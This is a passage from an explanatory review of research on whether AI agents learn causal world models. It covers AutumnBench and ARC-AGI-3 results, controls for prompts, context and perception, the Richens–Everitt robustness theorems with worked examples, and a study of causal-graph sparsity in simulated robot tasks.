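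Opus 4.6 clearly improved on masked frames and planning, but it did no better than o3 at detecting changes, the test closest to measuring whether a model notices that a causal mechanism is different. In 12 of the 43 environments, no model scored on any test.

Scores rose with the computing cost per problem in 25 of the 43 environments and stayed flat or fell in the other 18. By type of test, they rose in 16 environments for masked frames, 16 for planning and 14 for change detection. But the comparison is between cheaper and more expensive models, which differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model were given more computation.

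All these models are old by late 2026. The nearest guide to how newer ones would do is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on coloured grids in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each completed level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the player's and squaring the result, so a player who takes ten times as many actions as the baseline earns 1%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Models this strong would very likely do much better on AutumnBench than Opus 4.6 did. However, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a player notices that a familiar rule has changed, so their scores on that part of AutumnBench are harder to guess.

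### Experiments and resets

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how models explore and revise their beliefs. Each environment's program contains rules of the form "when this happens, do that", and the researchers counted how many each learner triggered at least once. People triggered 92.5% of the rules, while the five original models triggered between 69.3% (Qwen) and 82.5% (Claude 4 Sonnet). Models tended to score higher in environments where they triggered more of the rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40.

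This can explain only part of the difference. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25.6% even though its exploration had shown more than four fifths of the rules in action, so it failed to use evidence it already had.

People also reset more often than the models, and they seemed to do it for a purpose. The researchers compared the actions just before each reset with those just after it, using a similarity measure that is 1 when the two sequences are identical. People averaged 0.64, and the models averaged between 0.19 (o3) and 0.36 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Repeating almost the same actions with one small change is a good way to isolate a cause.

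However, the measure may make people's exploration look more deliberate than it is. It counts waiting as an action, and the human version of the game runs in real time, at three to eight steps a second. The program records a wait whenever a player doesn't act in time, whereas the models' version pauses until they choose an action. Two stretches of human play made up largely of automatic waits would look similar even if the player had no experiment in mind.

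The researchers also write that people clicked on more different cells than any model in every environment, but their table has many exceptions. In 6JKKA, for example, people clicked on 2.7 different cells on average and Claude 4 Sonnet on 9.0. The claim does hold in YS322, where people clicked on 75.7 and no model on more than 23.3.

### Other explanations for a low score

To check whether the instructions caused the models' low scores, Warrier and colleagues tried three other prompts on 24 tasks. One included worked examples from the human tutorial. No prompt brought a model close to the human score. The researchers call the differences between prompts modest, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with another. Chance could explain part of that gap with so few tasks, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

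Running out of context probably doesn't explain most of the scores. Every request included the full history of the model's actions and observations, which took up an average of 1.3% of Claude's available context and 23.3% of o3's. (The prompt told models that they could see only the most recent states.) But the history left out the model's private reasoning, so the model lost anything it hadn't written in its notes at the next step. This can affect scores a lot. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its chosen notes and 99.9% when its reasoning also carried over, even though the first run used a higher reasoning setting. AutumnBench doesn't include a comparison like this.

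AutumnBench also has no control for perception. People saw a coloured picture, while the models read lists of colour names. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when given the grid as raw numbers, but completed the level in 12 to 24 when given a picture of the same grid. This was a single trial, and that grid has 4,096 cells, compared with 256 in a typical AutumnBench environment. Still, a picture might prevent mistakes like Claude's confusion of "left" and "up".

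The most useful control is to tell the model the rules, as Alchemy's designers did. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) did this with 70 games that use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without the rules and 69 with them. So it could read the games, follow the instructions and plan well enough, but often could not discover the rules. The same may not hold for AutumnBench, where reading the grid is harder, but the control would be easy to run because every environment's rules already exist as a program.

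A model's tools also affect how well it discovers rules. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against everything they had seen, and use it to plan. Their system stops a plan as soon as a prediction turns out wrong. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with ordinary coding tools and 99.2% with this system.

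They then removed one part at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with written notes lowered the score to 58.8%, and letting plans continue after a wrong prediction lowered it to 52.4%. In that last version, 58% of all actions came after a prediction had already failed. Warrier and colleagues had described the same fault in the models they tested, which often kept to their original rules when the evidence contradicted them. Forcing the model to stop and reconsider can evidently correct much of this fault, so AutumnBench scores measure a model together with its tools and notes.

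### From coloured grids to camera images

AutumnBench gives a language model the exact colour of every cell, but most environments also have hidden variables, such as a timer, which the learner has to infer from what happens. The benchmark can therefore test whether a learner chooses informative experiments, works out hidden conditions and applies what it has learned to a new question. Like Alchemy, it makes the learner find the rules by acting, but the learner neither gains nor loses points while exploring.

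AutumnBench can't test whether a learner would find the right variables in camera images, because its grid cells never blur or change shade with the light. A model that handles these grids perfectly might still fail to tell a heavy block from its shadow in a camera image.

An agent with good vision would still need to explore. Banwait's system uses ordinary code to find the objects in a grid and their positions, and it reconstructed the layout of 23 unfamiliar games without error. But when it guessed from a single frame what each object did, it was right only 6% to 50% of the time.

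Warrier and colleagues suggest extending their protocol to robots and realistic physics. An informative version for visual world models would run each test twice, once with images and once with a list of the true variables, as in Alchemy. A learner that failed both would need to be tested again with the rules provided, as a further control.

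## What success under changed conditions shows about causal knowledge

An agent may keep doing well after researchers break a correlation or alter a mechanism. A theorem supports the conclusion that such an agent has learned the relevant causes, but only under conditions far stricter than any current benchmark meets.

### When robustness requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure how well it copes by its regret, calculated here from average reward. The agent makes a single decision, and the environment is a set of variables with a causal graph that includes all their common causes. The theorem has five main premises:

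1. The agent has low regret after every *local intervention*, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing it or adding 2 to it. The agent must also have low regret after every random mixture of these interventions. They can affect variables the agent never sees, and can hide some of its inputs.
2. The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told also qualifies.
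3. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing anything about it.
4. The decision does not influence any variable that affects the reward.
5. The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned cases where a variable affects the reward but never its average.

If an agent's regret is zero, anyone who knows the reward function can use the agent's decisions to work out the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the reward. If regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow roughly in proportion to it, and weak arrows may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

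### Reading a graph from an agent's bets

The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on, earning 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. It can't see the lamp or its switch, but it is told what an experimenter has done to them. The lamp is on with probability 0.8 when the switch is on and 0.1 when the switch is off. We don't know these probabilities and want to infer them from the agent's bets.

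The experimenter turns the switch on in every round, and leaves the lamp alone with probability q or otherwise forces it off. The agent knows q but not whether the lamp was forced off. The lamp is on with probability 0.8q, so the best bet changes from "off" to "on" at q = 0.625, where this probability reaches one half. When we see the agent change its bet there, we can calculate the probability that the lamp is on when left alone as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

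The experimenter then repeats this with the switch off, but forces the lamp on instead of off. The lamp is now on with probability 0.1q + (1 − q), so the best bet changes at q = 0.556, and the experimenter can calculate the 0.1 from that value. The two probabilities differ, so the switch must affect the lamp. If the switch and lamp were correlated only through a common cause, the two probabilities would be the same.

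In Richens and Everitt's version, the reward depends on both variables, so the same method would also reveal an effect of the lamp on the switch. For larger graphs, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the reward and works backwards to their causes.

Suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1. With the switch on, the agent might then change its bet anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, and our estimate of the 0.8 could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. If the switch changed the lamp's probability by only 0.05, we could not be sure that it had any effect.

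The theorem implies that the agent's policy carries the same information as the causal model, but the agent need not contain anything resembling a diagram. No training method can therefore produce such an agent from data that fit several graphs equally well, because one could identify the right graph from the agent's decisions. If the agent trains further after each change, the information may come from the new data, so its success does not show that it knew the graph beforehand.

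### Why the theorem excludes most reinforcement learning

The fourth premise holds for the lamp because betting on it doesn't turn it on or off. It also holds for most prediction and classification. But in most reinforcement learning, the agent earns reward by changing its environment. In block pushing, for example, the reward depends on where the agent moves the block. Block pushing, Pong, CoinRun and Alchemy are therefore outside the scope of the 2024 theorem.

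The premise matters to the proof because it ensures that the agent's bet does not change the probability that the lamp is on. If the bet could change this probability, there would be two unknown probabilities, one for each bet, and a single switching point could not reveal both.

Richens and Everitt expected the proof to work without this premise. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since proved a version for agents whose actions affect the environment (*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, 2025). Their method for extracting the causal knowledge uses optimal policies for the changed environments, so the demanding robustness requirement remains.

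### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the agent's goals instead. A goal can consist of up to n steps in a given order, such as reaching the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent must also see the whole state, and the environment must have finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and a route from any state to any other.

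Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an approximate world model, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and P̂ is the estimate of P derived from the agent's policy. If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error in P̂ is at most 0.1 for goals of length n = 51 and 0.01 for n = 5,001. An agent half as successful as the best possible one needs goals about twice as long to guarantee the same accuracy.

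The proof again relies on a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot tries to open a stiff drawer 100 times, and can aim either for at most r successes or for more than r. If it starts choosing the first when r reaches about 80, the drawer must open about 80% of the time.

The result does not apply to goals that end after one action. For these goals, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy then gives no useful bound on any transition probability, so success in very short tasks is poor evidence of a world model.

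They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error was smaller for agents that could handle longer goals.

This result covers tasks with many steps, but the causal knowledge it guarantees is more limited. The world model predicts the effects of the agent's own actions but may not specify how variables affect one another within a single step. Suppose pressing a button changes both a switch and a lamp. The transition probabilities usually fit "the switch controls the lamp" and "the lamp controls the switch" equally well, and the agent can reach every goal without knowing which is true. If someone cut the wire between them, the agent would need to know which is true. Richens and colleagues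 conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later relaxes some of the conditions. It requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals, and allows policies that choose at random. An agent that sees only part of the state may still have to remember differences that matter for its predictions in order to succeed. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test.

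### What a few altered environments can show

In an environment with ten yes-or-no variables, there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 ways to fix nine and leave one free. The 2024 theorem requires low regret in all of these cases and every mixture of them. The 2025 theorem needs fewer tests, on the order of n|A||S|² goals, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and n = 50, that is about 100,000 goals. By comparison, the main HackAtari study used about 30 variations across 17 games, and CausalWorld has 12 test protocols.

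No finite set of changes can fully meet the first theorem's premise, so success in a few variants is evidence only that the agent knows the relations those variants test. For example, suppose a robot can cross a yard quickly or slowly. Going fast earns 1 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, where the robot slips. Going slowly always earns 0.6. Rain and cleaners both wet the floor. The robot's policy is to go slowly if the floor looks wet and fast if it looks dry. If it can't see the floor, it goes slowly only when it is raining.

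We test the robot in three variants: one where the walls are a different colour, one where it rains twice as often, and one where the cleaners come on dry days. The robot can see the floor in all three, so it earns the highest possible reward each time. It would do so even if it had not learned whether rain causes wet floors or only tends to accompany them.

Now suppose it is too dark to see the floor, and the robot knows that a new roof keeps the rain off the yard. On a rainy day when the cleaners have not been, the floor is dry, but the robot goes slowly and earns 0.6 instead of 1. On a dry day when the cleaners have been, it goes fast and slips. Fifty more variants in daylight with different amounts of rain would not have exposed the problem, because the robot could still have looked at the floor. How much the variants reveal depends on which causal arrows they test and whether the agent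 can do without those arrows by observing the result directly.

Likewise, IMPALA's good score against Pong's lazy opponent tells us nothing about how it would cope if the ball bounced differently.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, give this more modest conclusion a mathematical form. They prove that any fixed, memoryless policy that isn't optimal falls far short of the best possible success rate at some sufficiently long goal, so it is unrealistic to assume that a real agent is good at everything. Instead, they use goals that each depend on one transition, and show that success at those goals limits the error for that transition:

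|P̂ − P| ≤ [1 / (2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P)] / (1 − 2δ)

With goals of depth 50, a failure rate of 5% and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.025. The agent's model of the rest of the environment could still be completely wrong. Certifying a transition also requires checking it against the true probability. Benchmark designers can do this in a simulator they built, but it would be much harder with a robot in a real kitchen.

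### Whether real tasks have sparse graphs

An agent that has learned a toy environment's causal graph may still struggle with a realistic environment. Many methods assume causal graphs are *sparse*, meaning most possible arrows are absent. Toy environments often fit this assumption well. In the ten-object colour chain that Wang and colleagues used to test causal dynamics learning, about 96% of the possible arrows are absent.

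Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, checked the assumption in eight tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a suite of simulated robots. They calculated how a tiny change in each state variable affects every variable at the next step:

J_ij = ∂s_i(t + 1) / ∂s_j(t)

If there is no arrow from variable j to variable i, this number is zero in every state. The researchers calculated it from the simulator's equations, using states that trained agents visited, and treated any value smaller than 10⁻¹² as zero.

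| Task | Possible arrows between state variables | Arrows absent in every sampled state |
|---|---|---|
| BallInCup | 64 | 0 |
| CartpoleBalance | 16 | 0 |
| FingerSpin | 36 | 0 |
| FingerTurnEasy | 36 | 0 |
| CheetahRun | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |
| WalkerRun | 324 | 17 (5.25%) |
| SwimmerSwimmer6 | 256 | 30 (11.72%) |
| ReacherHard | 16 | 3 (18.75%) |

The true graphs may be even denser, because an arrow inactive in these samples could be active in other states. Every part of the action also affected every state variable at some point.

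But many arrows are active only some of the time. In FingerTurnEasy, where a robotic finger turns an object, some influences are zero for about 85% of an episode. In one sequence, half of the influences were zero while the object spun freely, and none were zero while the finger pushed it. In BallInCup, the ball and cup affect each other less when the string between them is slack. These patterns usually last for several steps and then change abruptly, often when objects touch or separate.

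Pandaram and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks to predict the next state. The networks had far fewer near-zero influences than the simulator, even when trained on the true values of J. Penalising all influences brought the networks somewhat closer to the true pattern but made their predictions worse.

The results may overstate how dense the graphs are for practical purposes. With a cut-off of 10⁻¹², an influence far too weak to matter still counts as an arrow. The tasks also involve a single jointed body, sometimes with one other object, so moving one part affects the rest. A table with twenty separate objects would probably have a much sparser graph. The study covers only eight tasks. It also uses the simulator's state variables, so it doesn't show how sparse the relations would be among variables a model learns from images.

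Still, a method that learns one fixed graph could leave out almost nothing in these tasks. Its success in the colour chain is therefore weak evidence that it would help a walking robot. Methods such as FIOC-WM, which learn which objects are interacting at each moment, fit these results better. In Ke and colleagues' block-pushing environment, interactions also change over time, since blocks affect one another only when they are adjacent. To test whether a method has learned such changes, a benchmark would have to score its graph separately for different states, such as before and during contact, rather than use a single structural Hamming distance for the whole environment.

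### Whether large models need an explicit graph

The theorems apply to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its design, so they do not rule out a large network learning the same causal knowledge from varied enough data without separate object codes or an explicit graph. Richens and colleagues argue that their result favours building world models in explicitly, since agents need them anyway. But an explicit world model need not include an explicit causal graph.

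Results for Ding and colleagues' causal layer and Kapl and colleagues' object codes suggest that some of the evidence for structured models may also reflect extra training or a small comparison network.

In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Keon Woo Kim (2026) proposes training monolithic, object-based and causal models with the same amount of computation, then testing how well they predict the effects of interventions outside the training distribution. If the monolithic models did as well as the others, the case for explicit structure would be overstated. Kim expects the monolithic models to do well on changes of action that occurred in training, but much worse on interventions involving new objects and on delayed effects. Kim expects structured models to lose less accuracy in those two cases.

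A fair comparison would also give every model the same data, including the same interventions and any labels of the true variables. The computation counted for each model would have to include pre-training the encoder and tuning the settings. Ideally, the test would cover several model sizes, since structure might help a small model and make no difference to a large one. If the gap on unfamiliar interventions closed as the models grew, more computation could replace explicit structure. If the gap stayed the same or widened, that would be good evidence that the structure itself helps.
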